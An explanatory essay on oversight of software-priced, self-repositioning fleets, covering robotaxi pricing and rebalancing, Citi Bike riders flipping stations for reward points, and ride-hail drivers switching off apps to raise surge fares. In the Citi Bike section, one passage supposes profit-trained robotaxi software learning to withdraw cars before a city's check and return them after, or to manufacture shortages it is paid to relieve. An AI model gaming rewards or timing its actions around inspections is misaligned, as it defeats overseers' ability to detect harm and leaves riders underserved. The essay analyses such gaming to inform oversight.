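# Oversight of AI-controlled assets that set their own prices and move themselves

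## How software sets an asset's price and place

Dynamic pricing means changing a price as demand changes, as airlines and hotels do. Rebalancing means moving idle vehicles from places with too many to places with too few. Companies that run driverless taxis use software for both. Some of the same questions arise for shared bicycles, which people still have to ride or carry to the next place, and for grid batteries, which stay where they are while software decides when to buy and sell power.

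All of these are assets, meaning physical things that earn money through use. The operator is the company whose software controls a fleet of them, and an overseer is a person or body, inside or outside the operator, whose job is to notice and correct harmful behaviour. That job is getting larger. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). According to state data, its cars gave about 51,000 rides a day in California that September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nobody could review that many fares and empty drives one at a time.

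### One car over one hour

At 5:00 p.m. a robotaxi drops a passenger in a residential district. The operator's software counts the idle cars in each zone, the cars due to arrive there soon, the riders waiting and the latest requests, and uses these counts to forecast where the next requests will come from. Offices are emptying downtown, so the software raises fares for trips that start there to 1.3 times their usual level. It lowers fares a little in the residential district and sets a target for the number of idle cars in each zone. The residential district has more than its target, so the car drives four miles back downtown empty and parks at 5:15. At 5:21 someone requests a ride that usually costs $20, gets a quote of $26 and accepts. The car drops this rider at 5:45. The software records the fare, the cost of both drives, the rider's wait and the number of people who saw a price but didn't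 book, for use in its next forecast.

The example hour is invented, but its main features appear in real fleets. Waymo's rider help page, *Trip pricing*, lists several things that can change a fare, including demand at the time of the request and demand and availability around the pickup and dropoff points. It doesn't give their weights. Electrek reported an email telling riders that fares might be higher at busy times "to help manage demand for rides". Empty drives are common too. According to Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles from July to September 2026 had no rider aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so there were about 3.9 empty miles per ride.

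Engineers call this arrangement a control loop: measure, predict, price, move, measure again. Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, simulate it in steps of three minutes, which makes twenty rounds in an hour. In each round the software picks a number *s* between 0 and 1 for every zone, and the fare for a trip starting there is

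fare = 2 × *s* × usual fare

so that *s* = 0.65 turns a $20 trip into a $26 one. It also picks the share of idle cars each zone should hold. Riders then choose between the fleet and another way of travelling, those who choose the fleet wait up to six minutes, and a separate calculation finds the cheapest way to move idle cars toward the targets. The score for the round is profit: fares, minus the running costs of trips with passengers, minus the running costs of empty ones. A rider who gives up affects that score only through the missing fare.

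Keeping a car parked is often the profitable choice. Templeton (2018), in *Surges and fleets, and whether your robotaxi ride will be cheap*, estimated that a moving car costs around $20 an hour, perhaps falling to $6 for small electric cars, while a parked one costs pennies an hour. Templeton compared two ways of selling a car's 300,000 miles of life. Selling every mile at 50 cents brings in $150,000 over six years. Selling 50,000 of those miles at 30 cents to fill quiet hours, and the rest at 50 cents, brings in $140,000 over five years, and finishing a year sooner saves only about $1,200 in parking and interest. These estimates are old and describe a business that barely existed, but the reasoning still matters for anyone overseeing a fleet. Cars parked while fares stay undiscounted may be a sign of withholding (keeping usable supply out of a market so that the price rises), or the operator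 may simply be avoiding wear on tyres and batteries.

### Three levers that can replace one another

The operator in the example used two tools, the price of use and the asset's own movement. A third is the movement incentive, a payment, discount or reward to someone else for moving an asset or serving a place. If downtown is ten cars short, the operator can raise downtown fares until ten riders give up, cut fares for trips toward downtown so that paying passengers bring the cars in, or send ten cars there empty. If the cars have human drivers, it can also pay ten of them to go.

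*Joint Pricing and Rebalancing of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Wollenstein-Betech, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2020) shows when prices alone can keep a fleet balanced. In every zone, the number of trips that start each hour must equal the number that end there, and the fleet must have more cars than those trips keep busy. For example, if 100 trips start each hour and each lasts half an hour, passengers occupy 50 cars at any time, so the fleet needs more than 50. The paper proves that such prices always exist by setting every fare so high that nobody rides. No trips then start or end, so every zone is balanced. An overseer who tracked only balance would therefore not notice that the fleet was carrying no passengers.

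Adding empty drives frees the fare from the work of balancing, and the operator can then set it for profit. With New York taxi data, Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues found that choosing fares and empty drives together raised profit by 7% to 40%, depending on the method they compared it with. The gain varies a good deal between places, as Toft and colleagues' results for a single fleet over one simulated evening hour show:

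| How the fleet sets fares and positions | Profit, San Francisco | Profit, southern Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fares, no rebalancing | $6,345 | $16,283 |
| Usual fares, idle cars spread evenly | $9,470 | $18,222 |
| Learned fares, no rebalancing | $8,629 | $17,004 |
| Usual fares, learned rebalancing | $10,037 | $18,499 |
| Learned fares and learned rebalancing | $12,286 | $18,504 |

In San Francisco, where demand is very uneven across the city, learned fares and learned rebalancing together clearly outperformed either alone. In southern Manhattan, adding learned fares to learned rebalancing gained the operator about $4, far less than the variation between test runs. But fares rose, and the fleet carried fewer passengers than it did at the usual fares.

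An operator can reduce service through either price or location, so a rule that limits only one may just shift the problem to the other. If its fares are capped, it can still pull cars out of a poor district, and if it must keep cars there, it can still set fares too high for residents. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats raising fares and withdrawing cars as the two main ways for a profit-seeking robotaxi operator to lower its service, and it studies a separate penalty for each.

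Human and driverless fleets differ most in the third lever. A driver can turn down a payment to cross town, but a robotaxi goes where the software sends it, and Kügler and colleagues note that its operator can also set fares without considering what drivers will accept. Evidence about paying people to move bicycles or cars therefore doesn't apply within a robotaxi fleet. It is more relevant when a city pays or fines the operator. In Kügler and colleagues' model, the regulator observes how well the fleet serves each zone and adjusts the fines zone by zone, less often than the operator changes its fares. Software trained to maximise profit then responds to those fines.

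### Fixed rules, learned policies and assets that own themselves

"Spread the idle cars evenly" is a fixed rule written by a person. An overseer can read it, and it stays the same from day to day. It also performs fairly well. In the San Francisco simulation, its profit came within 6% of the profit from learned rebalancing at the same fares.

A learned policy comes from training, such as reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft uses this method. The software matches a driver with a rider and receives a signal, such as the revenue from the trip. It uses that signal to update its estimate of how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. Later matches favour places with high estimates. Lyft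 rolled this out globally in 2021, with the estimates updating in real time.

Uber uses a related method in over 400 cities and retrains its model weekly, according to its *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. It uses the same learned estimates to match driverless cars on its platform with riders and to decide where those cars wait. Both companies describe learning only where a car is worth having, while the software in the simulations learned fares and positions together. Waymo's published list doesn't show whether a formula or a trained model sets its fares. In all of these fleets, a company is responsible for the software and can change it. Uber's system, for instance, automatically relies less on the learned estimates when their accuracy drops.

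Some people have proposed assets that operate without a company. *The Future of Money* (Duivestein, 2014) records that Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer and Bitcoin developer, talked about machines as economic agents at Edinburgh's Turing Festival in August 2013. The BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* gives the fullest account of Hearn's car, which he offered as a "thought experiment". It would bid for rides on an open exchange, pay for its own fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers to improve its code. Cars with surplus earnings would pool them to order new ones from a factory, and each new car would repay this "birth loan" with a share of its profits. If a city had too many cars, a car could park and switch itself off, drive to another city, or go bankrupt and be scrapped. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large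 fleets would buy and build more cheaply and would out-compete cars on their own. The growth of company fleets since then supports Bailey's view.

In *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?*, Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016) applied the idea to land. For their art project, terra0, they imagined a forest that sells logging licences through a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by set rules), uses the income to buy out its founders, and becomes its own sole shareholder. The simplest version would check satellite pictures every six months and follow fixed rules. A more ambitious one would adjust its prices using market data, and the most ambitious would set up competing copies of itself. Seidler and colleagues wrote that no such autonomous agents existed yet, except perhaps computer viruses.

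The projects terra0 later built are much more modest. *Premna Daemon* (2018) was, according to the LAS Art Foundation, a bonsai with sensors that could hire caretakers with money donated by visitors. Autonomous Forest, launched in 2025, owns real woodland, but *Building a DAO Within German Law* (Seidler, 2026) presents it as a non-profit association whose human members decide together. The newsletter Bankless describes its aim as taking a forest out of the market. The self-owning car and the self-owning commercial forest remain proposals. If anyone built one, an overseer would have no operator to call and would need another way to change the code or stop the machine.

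### Gaming, swings and bad equilibria

Gaming means earning a reward by producing the signal that triggers it instead of the intended result. Shop staff who are paid for every complaint they resolve may log trivial complaints in order to close them. Software can do this without intent, since training strengthens whatever raises the score. Kügler and colleagues had to guard against one version. Suppose 100 people in a district want to travel, 80 request a robotaxi at the usual fare, and the fleet carries 60, or 75% of those who asked. If the software raises the fare until only 60 people request a car, the fleet serves 100% of requests but carries nobody extra. Kügler and colleagues divide by everyone who wanted to travel, by whatever means, which gives 60% in both cases.

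Feedback can be unstable when its effects are delayed, as in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so you turn the tap; nothing happens, so you turn it further; then it scalds you and you turn it too far back. The swing depends on both the delay and the gain, which is how strongly a system reacts to an imbalance it has measured. Suppose again that downtown is ten cars short and that the drive there takes nine minutes. Every three minutes the software sends one car for each missing one. If it counts only the cars already standing downtown, it sends ten immediately, ten more after three minutes and another ten after six, so thirty cars arrive when only ten were needed. If it had sent one car for every three missing each time, about ten would have arrived. Both Toft and colleagues and Kügler and colleagues avoid sending too many by giving the software a count of cars already on their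 way. This works within one fleet, but when Toft and colleagues simulate two rival operators, neither has data on the other's cars, so both could respond to the same shortage.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone, though it may still be bad for everyone. (Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues use the word differently, for a fleet whose queues do not grow.) When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than when all were seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees less. Robotaxis could produce a similar result in a suburb where cars rarely wait. Residents stop opening the app, so the software records little demand and sends fewer cars. An operator that tried sending some would find hardly any riders, and a resident who tried the app would find no car, so both would have reason to keep staying away.

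All of these cases can happen without anyone making a decision that looks wrong at the time. Azagirre and colleagues give a small example with two drivers and two riders. At 6:00 the first rider asks for a car. Driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two, so B is the obvious choice. At 6:01 a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is already taken, so A has to go, and the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes of driving. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second would have taken 3 + 5 = 8 minutes, so the best choice given what was known at 6:00 made the total 50% longer.

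Uber describes the same difficulty across a whole city, where a match that improves the balance in one place can cause shortages and higher fares in another, and the full effect often appears only hours later. When free cars are scarce, such choices can compound into what economists call a wild goose chase. The nearest free car is far away, the long drive to the pickup keeps it from other riders, and the next pickup is longer still. An overseer who checked any single dispatch would see the nearest free car heading to a waiting rider. The problem is visible only in totals, such as the share of the fleet's time spent driving to pickups and how that share changes over the evening.

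## Citi Bike's rewards for moving bicycles, and the riders who gamed them

Citi Bike is New York City's shared-bicycle system. Lyft owns and operates it under a contract with the city, and riders took over 44 million trips on about 37,000 bicycles in 2024, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Reimagining Citi Bike* (2025). A member unlocks a bike at one docking station and returns it at any other with a free dock. Since 2016 Citi Bike has run a programme called Bike Angels, which gives points to riders who move bikes from full stations to empty ones. Riders can exchange the points for gift cards and other rewards. A few riders learned to earn points by creating shortages and then relieving them.

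### Why stations fill and empty

Commuters empty the stations in residential districts every morning and fill the ones near offices, and in the evening the flow reverses. Riders can find no bike at the start of a trip or no free dock at the end. Hills add to the imbalance, and Lyft staff describe people riding down to work from parts of the Upper West Side and nobody bringing the bikes back up. Lyft sends vans to correct the larger imbalances, posts attendants at the busiest stations to take in and hand out extra bikes, and relies on Bike Angels for moves within a neighbourhood.

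Higher prices at busy stations could help rebalance the bikes. But *Analytics and Bikes* (Freund et al., 2019) explains that city governments required Motivate, which ran Citi Bike before Lyft bought it, to offer annual plans with unlimited rides. Such plans make it hard to charge members more for taking a station's last bike, though the operator can still reward someone for bringing one back.

Choosing which rides to reward takes a forecast, because a full station isn't always a problem. One rider complained on Twitter in 2015 that workers were removing bikes from Madison Square Park at 2:30, when people would need them to get home at 5. Freund and colleagues handle this with a user dissatisfaction function, *D*(*b*). It gives the number of people likely to find no bike or no dock at a station over the coming hours if the station has *b* bikes now. The value of bringing one more bike is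 then

value = *D*(*b*) − *D*(*b* + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the extra bike saves one future rider from a failed trip. At −1, it takes a dock that somebody would have needed. Each added bike helps no more than the one before it. To keep the calculation manageable, the model treats every station separately and assumes that a rider who finds no bike gives up, even if there is a full station around the corner.

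### Fixed rewards, real-time rewards and learned ones

In the first trial, Motivate labelled each station as a place to take bikes from, a place to return them to, or neutral. The labels stayed the same throughout each rush hour and on every weekday, so riders could plan around them, but the labels didn't adjust to daily changes in demand. In a 2018 study that Freund and colleagues summarise, Chung, Freund and Shmoys used the formula above to analyse the trial's rides. They found that most rewarded rides had helped, while a noticeable share had done nothing or made things worse.

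They then tested how often the labels would need to change. Updating them every 15 minutes was enough to reward exactly the right rides, and updating once an hour kept more than 97.5% of the benefit. Freund wrote in Scientific American's *How Bike Sharing Can Be More Efficient* that real-time information could increase the effect of the rewards by around 15%. Citi Bike began using real-time information in the summer of 2017, according to Cornell University, updating the labels every 30 minutes at first and later every 15.

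Freund and colleagues estimated that achieving the same effect with vehicles would cost over $1 million a year. MIT Sloan reports Motivate's own figure that Bike Angels did roughly 30% of New York's rebalancing. The test of update times is limited because it used rides from the trial with fixed labels, when riders couldn't change a station's label by moving bikes and so had no reason to try. It shows how well frequent updates would have tracked need if riders behaved as before, but not how riders would respond to the updates.

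How much to pay is a separate question, and Singla, Santoni and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems*, designed software to learn the answer. When a rider asks for a bike, an app may offer money for using a different station within walking distance. Let *p* be the payment, *F*(*p*) the share of riders who would accept it, *B* the budget and *N* the number of riders. The best single payment is the one that makes

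min( *F*(*p*), *B* / (*N* × *p*) )

as large as possible. The first term is the share of riders willing to move and the second is the share the budget can cover. Suppose there is €100 for 200 riders. At €0.50, the budget could pay everyone but only 30% accept. At €2, 90% would accept but the money runs out after 25%. At €1, 60% would accept and the budget covers 50%, so €1 is the best of the three.

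The operator doesn't know *F* in advance, so the software tries different payments and records riders' answers. It adds a bonus to its estimate for any payment it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. In simulations built on Boston data, it came close to the best fixed payment in less than a simulated day. Singla and colleagues also ran a 30-day trial in Mainz, Germany, but it had too few participants for the software to learn from, so they set the payment from a survey. Riders accepted about 60% of the offers, and fewer when the walk was longer. The trial is good evidence that people will change stations for money, but the evidence for the learned payments comes from simulation.

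### What the points are worth

New York's points depend on how badly a station needs bikes added or removed. According to Maag (2024), in the New York Times article *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*, taking a bike from a completely full station earns up to four points, and docking it at an empty one earns up to four more. Anyone who moves at least four bikes in 24 hours gets triple points, so a single ride can earn (4 + 4) × 3 = 24. Citi Bike tells members that the scores change every 15 minutes, starting on the hour.

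The value of a point depends on how a rider spends it. Citi Bike's *Rewards* page lists gift cards from $10 for 100 points to $200 for 1,000, so a point is worth 10 cents to a rider who redeems 100 and 20 cents to one who saves up 1,000. Ten points also buy ten minutes on an electric bike. Citi Bike raised the value of that credit from $2.50 to $2.70 in January 2026, along with its e-bike fees.

Most members use the programme casually. In *2000 Citi Bike Miles Later*, Rosales (2024) describes choosing between nearby stations by their points and sometimes walking an extra block or two. A friend of his spends a few hours once or twice a year collecting as many points as possible to pay for e-bike rides, and Citi Bike wants both kinds of use.

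### How station flipping worked

Maag watched a crew of seven riders on a Tuesday in August 2024. At 10:00 they began taking bikes from the station at Broadway and 53rd Street. Each rode one block east to Seventh Avenue, docked the bike, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the Seventh Avenue station was full. At 10:15 the scores changed, and every bike brought back to Broadway earned the maximum. The crew then began riding the bikes back to Broadway, running to Seventh Avenue to fetch each one.

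To estimate what one cycle could pay, suppose each of the seven riders moves a bike every three minutes, or five every 15 minutes.

| Time | What the crew does | Points | Value at 20 cents a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:15 | Rides 35 bikes from Broadway to Seventh Avenue | 0 (assumed) | $0 |
| 10:15–10:30 | Rides the same 35 bikes back | 35 × 24 = 840 | $168 |
| Whole cycle | Leaves every bike where it started | 840 | $168 |

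Each rider makes $24 in half an hour. If they keep going, the scores at 10:30 will reward the eastward trip, and from then on they will earn money in both directions. Each rider will then make $96 an hour for as long as they can keep it up and nobody else takes bikes from the stations or adds any.

Maag says a rider could make $6,000 a month under ideal conditions and with a lot of work. At $4.80 a ride, that takes 1,250 rides, or about 42 a day. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told Fox 5 New York's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* that he made between $1,000 and $2,000 a month over the summer. He said others who did nothing else could make $7,000 or $8,000. These are riders' own accounts, which don't separate flipping from ordinary moves. Lyft told Maag that fewer than 10 of the tens of thousands of Angels in New York had flipped stations.

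### Years of tolerance, then a warning

Several Angels told Maag that they remembered flipping from before the Covid pandemic, which would mean that Lyft tolerated it for more than four years. In late August 2024, the company warned suspected riders by email that it could remove them from the programme. A few days later, six of them were back at the Broadway station but making longer trips in various directions. Flipping had resumed by one Wednesday morning in September, when people watching an independent map of the system saw 77 bikes at the Broadway station at 10:00. By 10:04, 22 had gone, and 31 had appeared on Seventh Avenue. Dozens of docks switched between full and empty for the next three hours.

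Lyft then banned moving bikes between stations, alone or with others, in a way that increases the points on offer. The ban is in Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024), updated that November, which also allow Lyft to cap the points a rider earns, take back points from "unintended exploitation of the algorithm", and close the rider's account. In December 2025, Citi Bike's rewards page still offered a top reward of $200 for 1,000 points, the same 20 cents a point that Maag had reported.

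Riders also continued to compete for points. In *I Tried to Dethrone New York City's Greatest Citi Bike Angel*, Van Pelt (2026) describes spending 30 days trying to overtake NS143, the rider who has long led the public leaderboard. Van Pelt rode for 15 hours on the first day and was still more than 100 points behind.

### The fault in the reward

The Broadway station really was empty, and a returned bike would have helped the next person looking for one, so I disagree with Maag that the algorithm wrongly treated the crew's work as a true emergency. The problem was that the programme rewarded the crew for refilling the station without penalising them for emptying it.

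Suppose the dissatisfaction function predicts that 2 people would fail to get a bike or a dock with the two stations as the crew found them, and 12 would fail after the crew had moved the bikes out. Moving the bikes out adds 10 expected failures, and moving them back removes those 10. If riders gained a point for each expected failure they removed and lost one for each they added, the cycle would earn −10 + 10 = 0. According to Citi Bike's help page, a trip earns no points if it starts at a station in need of bikes or ends at one in need of docks. The page mentions no deduction. The cycle therefore earns 0 + 10 = 10, and the crew can repeat it.

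Flipping was also more profitable because scores were fixed for 15 minutes. The first bike returned to an empty station is worth much more to riders than the thirtieth, but both could earn the same reward. Scoring each station separately, as the published model did, would also raise the rewards for flipping. If the current software still does this, it would give an empty station a high score even with a full one a block away, although most people who found no bike at Broadway could have walked to Seventh Avenue.

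Citi Bike had already met a similar problem with its e-bikes. Members could take one without the usual charge when a station had no ordinary bikes available, so some used the button that marks a bike as broken to make every ordinary bike unavailable. Lyft blamed this for a fall in ordinary-bike availability from 90% to 50% in May 2023, according to Streetsblog NYC (2023). It kept waiving the charge but reduced the motor's power on these rides, which made a fake shortage less rewarding to create. Honest members who met a real shortage also got the weaker motor. Ride-hailing drivers can likewise create a shortage by switching off their apps at an airport.

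Singla and colleagues considered cheating. Their system pays nothing to riders whose nearest station already needs help, a rule that improved its efficiency by over 50% in simulation. Riders might lie about their location to get around this, so the Mainz app read it from the phone. But the analysis covers only lies about location and about how much riders would need to be paid for a detour. It takes the number of bikes at each station as given, so it doesn't cover a crew that empties a station without telling either lie. Singla and colleagues also argue that one rider's answers barely affect the learned payment. That is reasonable for a single rider, but less so for a group that agrees to refuse low offers.

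An operator can move its robotaxis without paying anyone, but it could still profit from flipping if a city paid it to serve a district. Suppose the city checks the district every 15 minutes and pays $5 for each robotaxi that enters while there are fewer than five idle cars there. Software trained to maximise profit could learn to pull cars out just before the check and send them back just after it. It would not need accomplices or physical effort, and the empty drives would look like ordinary rebalancing. Software could also learn to create shortages if the operator's engineers rewarded it during training for each shortage it relieved. The zone-by-zone fines that Kügler and colleagues study are safer in this respect, because an operator that lowers service in a district risks a fine.

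### Possible remedies and what they cost honest riders

Lyft's terms forbid "chained" rides, in which each ride starts where the last one ended, if the chain earns more than a single ride with the same overall result. The Broadway crew ran back on foot between rides, so this clause would not cover most of what they did. The broader ban on raising the points on offer covers them, but it is hard to apply by formula because anyone who takes a station's last bike raises the points for refilling it.

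Software could instead cancel out opposite moves between the same two stations, whoever makes them. If it did this over a whole day, a commuter whose rides downtown in the morning and home later both helped would earn nothing. If it did this over an hour, the commuter would keep both rewards, but an honest Angel who refilled a station that a crew had just emptied would earn nothing. Deducting points for harmful rides would avoid both problems, because the system would score each ride as it happens. But it would also penalise members for taking the last bike to work, and it would have little effect on a rider with no points to lose.

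Citi Bike could add a cooldown, denying points when a rider returns a bike to a station it left within the past hour. This would affect few honest riders other than those running short errands. Limiting how often a person can repeat a route would do more harm, because riding back and forth between a full station and an empty one may be the most useful thing an Angel can do at rush hour. Epperson told Fox 5 New York that bikes almost always need moving from Sixth Avenue toward Broadway in the morning.

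*Hacking the "Bike Angels" System for Moving Bikeshares* (Schneier, 2024) drew several suggestions from readers, including updating the scores at random times. A crew would then not know how long it had to wait, but it could watch the app and start back when the score rose. Random updates would also make it harder for other riders to plan. More frequent updates would help somewhat, since the score would drop as the station refilled. Less frequent updates could be exploited in a different way, because if scores were fixed for an hour, a crew could move bikes out for no points and back for full points several times.

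**Counting nearby stations.** Another of Schneier's readers proposed a smaller reward for an empty station with full ones nearby. This looks like the best of these ideas, because it corrects an error in how Citi Bike measures need and would improve the rewards even if nobody cheated. A crew would have to use stations farther apart, so it could move fewer bikes an hour. The change would be worse for people who can't easily walk the extra block, and for Angels who make very short but useful trips.

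**Limits on each rider.** In the first 18 days of September 2024, NS143 earned 19,394 points, an average of 1,077 a day. Riders told Maag that a total like that takes many full days of strenuous work. A cap of 500 points a day would cut such a rider's reward by more than half, while a flipper could still make $100 a day. Caps limit the loss from gaming, but they are a poor way to distinguish cheats from very hard workers.

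Schneier suggested looking for the pattern in the data and banning the people responsible, while accepting that detection would be imperfect. Outsiders found the pattern using a public map. But if Lyft knew about flipping for years, as the riders say, better detection alone would not have ended it sooner.

### Cheats, or workers with some leverage

On Reddit, other Citi Bike members called flipping "parasitic behavior" and asked Lyft to revoke the flippers' memberships. They complained that a subscriber might reach a station and find that someone had emptied or filled it for money. The public also depends on Citi Bike, and the New York City Comptroller's *Riding Forward* (2023) had already criticised its performance. The flippers replied that the harm was small. One told Maag that Lyft could change the algorithm if it wanted something else, but Epperson conceded that flipping was "not really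 in the spirit of the program".

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford who studies the ethics of algorithms, sided with the flippers. He told Maag that Bike Angels do essential work for Lyft without the health insurance and paid holidays that Lyft gives the roughly 1,000 employees who move and maintain bikes. Lyft's terms say that Angels are neither employees nor contractors. Mittelstadt saw a wider shift of power toward technology companies and was pleased that a few people had taken some back, as long as nobody resorted to intimidation.

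His point about pay is strong for Angels who move bikes where riders need them. It is weaker as a defence of flipping, which produced nothing useful for Lyft or anyone else and inconvenienced other riders. The extent of the inconvenience is uncertain, because neither side gave a count of the people who found the Broadway station empty. Another station was a block away, so probably most of them had a short walk and a few missed a trip.

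## Reagan National Airport and the drivers who switched off

Uber and Lyft use software to set fares, but they can't decide how many cars are available because their human drivers turn the apps on and off when they like. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, D.C., raised fares by turning off their apps together, waiting for the surge fee to climb, and then coming back. The surge fee is the part of a fare that rises when demand exceeds the supply the software detects. The drivers could create a shortage from their phones, whereas the Citi Bike crew had to ride 35 bikes down the block.

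### What happened in the parking lot

The local television station WJLA first reported the story in May 2019. *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes a lot outside the airport where 120 to 150 drivers waited, sometimes for hours, for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all turned off their apps for a minute or two. Uber's and Lyft's software then found no available drivers and raised the surge fee. When the fee was high enough, the drivers turned their apps back on and took rides at the higher fare.

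Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes one driver who said that drivers knew when the planes would land and switched off their apps five minutes before. The surge fee would reach $10 or $12, and sometimes $19, and the driver said "everyone will get the surge."

The drivers said they did it because their pay no longer covered their expenses. One accused Uber of taking 35% to 40% of the money. The week before, drivers in many cities had also turned off their apps, in a strike over pay and their lack of employee benefits. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, didn't deny the practice at the airport. It told ABC News that wages had been falling for years and that drivers were finding ways to work together "within Uber and Lyft's terms".

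Lyft said that fraudulent behaviour violated its guidelines and that drivers could lose their accounts for it. It also disputed the complaint about pay, saying that most drivers averaged $20 an hour. Uber said that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed and that it had technical safeguards against it.

Some evidence suggests the practice spread beyond one parking lot. According to *Not fare*, an article on the motoring site Driving.co.uk, academics interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum. In one exchange, a London driver told others to stay logged off until the surge. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) describes a driver at Los Angeles airport who wanted someone to hold up a sign at the entrance telling everyone to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the usual level. In *Optimal Strategies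 in Platform Economies*, a 2021 dissertation, Tripathy reports hearing of similar behaviour in China from researchers at Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company. Forum posts show that drivers had the idea, but they are poor evidence of how often it worked.

Lior Zalmanson, who studies ride-hailing at the University of Haifa, told ABC News that only Uber could detect these patterns with near certainty. But a company may not always want to stop them. It keeps a share of each fare, and Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023) show in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* that it can profit from the drivers' scheme if riders keep booking at the higher price. An overseer inside the company might then have to stop a scheme that was raising the company's revenue. Nothing in the public record shows that this affected how Uber or Lyft responded.

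### A game with two drivers

A driver who switches off alone may simply lose a ride. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a small game to work out when switching off pays. Two drivers are waiting. *D* is the average number of riders who want a car, which lies between 1 and 2, and *S* is the number of drivers online. If there are enough drivers online for everyone (*S* ≥ *D*), riders pay the base fare. Otherwise

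fare = base fare + maximum surge × (*D* − *S*) / *D*

so that the surge fee reaches its maximum when nobody is online.

A driver who has switched off can come back and accept a ride before the software lowers the fare. But if the other driver stayed online, that driver has already taken the first rider, and only *D* − 1 riders are left on average. The expected earnings are therefore:

- both online: each earns *D*/2 × the base fare
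- one offline: the online driver earns the full raised fare, and the offline driver earns (*D* − 1) × that fare
- both offline: each earns *D*/2 × the highest fare

If the base fare is 1, the maximum surge is 1 and demand is 1.5, each driver earns 0.75 when both are online. If one switches off, the fare rises to 1 + 0.5/1.5 = 1.33. The online driver earns the full fare and the offline driver earns half of it, or 0.67. If both switch off, the fare is 2 and each earns 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The table includes two other cases.

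| Demand | Maximum surge | Both online | One offline: online driver / offline driver | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 each | 1.33 / 0.67 | 1.50 each |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.90 each | 1.44 / 1.16 | 1.80 each |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 each | 1.08 / 0.22 | 0.90 each |

At a demand of 1.5 there are two equilibria. If both drivers are online, a driver who switches off alone sees his payoff drop from 0.75 to 0.67. If both are offline, a driver who comes back early sees it drop from 1.5 to 1.33. Which equilibrium they settle into depends on trust. On these numbers, switching off is the better bet for a driver who thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same. Drivers who wait together in one lot can agree to switch off far more easily than drivers spread around a city.

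At a demand of 1.8, each driver does better by switching off, whatever the other does. With a maximum surge of 1, this starts at a demand of about 1.58. Two drivers who had never spoken could both withhold their cars because each had worked out the payoffs. An overseer who looked only for messages between drivers would miss this.

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both drivers would earn more if both switched off (0.90 instead of 0.60), but each would earn even more by staying online while the other is offline. So both stay online, and riders pay the base fare.

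### Do the drivers gain?

Real drivers make this choice repeatedly and in larger groups. In a simulation with 160 drivers and constant demand, Schröder and colleagues let drivers switch off to raise their joint income, but for no more than 20 minutes at a time and only once per ride. The surge fee spiked briefly and repeatedly, and drivers averaged $13.64 an hour, compared with $12.07 when everyone stayed online. The simulation shows that drivers' incentives are enough to cause spikes, but it is weaker evidence of how long real spikes should last, because the researchers chose the 20-minute limit.

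Yu and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion for drivers. In their model, the fare can only rise or fall gradually. In the main example, all the drivers switch off when the fare, minus the driver's costs for the trip, falls to 0.3, and return when it reaches 0.9. Nobody gains by coming back early, because a driver who is almost alone online will probably have a long drive to the next pickup. When everyone returns, there are too many cars, so the software lowers the fare. Many drivers get their rides at low fares before the cycle starts again.

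In this example, drivers' total gain is 78% lower than it would be at the steady fare the company was aiming for. Yu and colleagues prove that in a dense enough market, and under mild assumptions about what riders will pay, every stable cycle of this kind leaves drivers worse off in total. Yet switching off is an equilibrium, so a driver who sees this still can't do better by acting alone. Riders as a group are better off in the example because they pay less on average. That result depends on the assumption that riders who find no car leave immediately, but in practice some would wait at the kerb.

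The models differ mainly in how much of the high fare drivers can collect before it falls. WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan locked in the higher fare when they came back. That is closer to Schröder and colleagues' two-driver game. If the software had lowered the fare with each ride as the lot emptied, the first few drivers would have done well and the rest might have lost money by waiting.

### Looking for the same pattern elsewhere

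Outsiders usually can't see how many drivers are online, but anyone can ask for a price. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million price estimates from Uber for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of the routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centres, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities. They requested an estimate for each route every 2 to 30 seconds for three to seven days.

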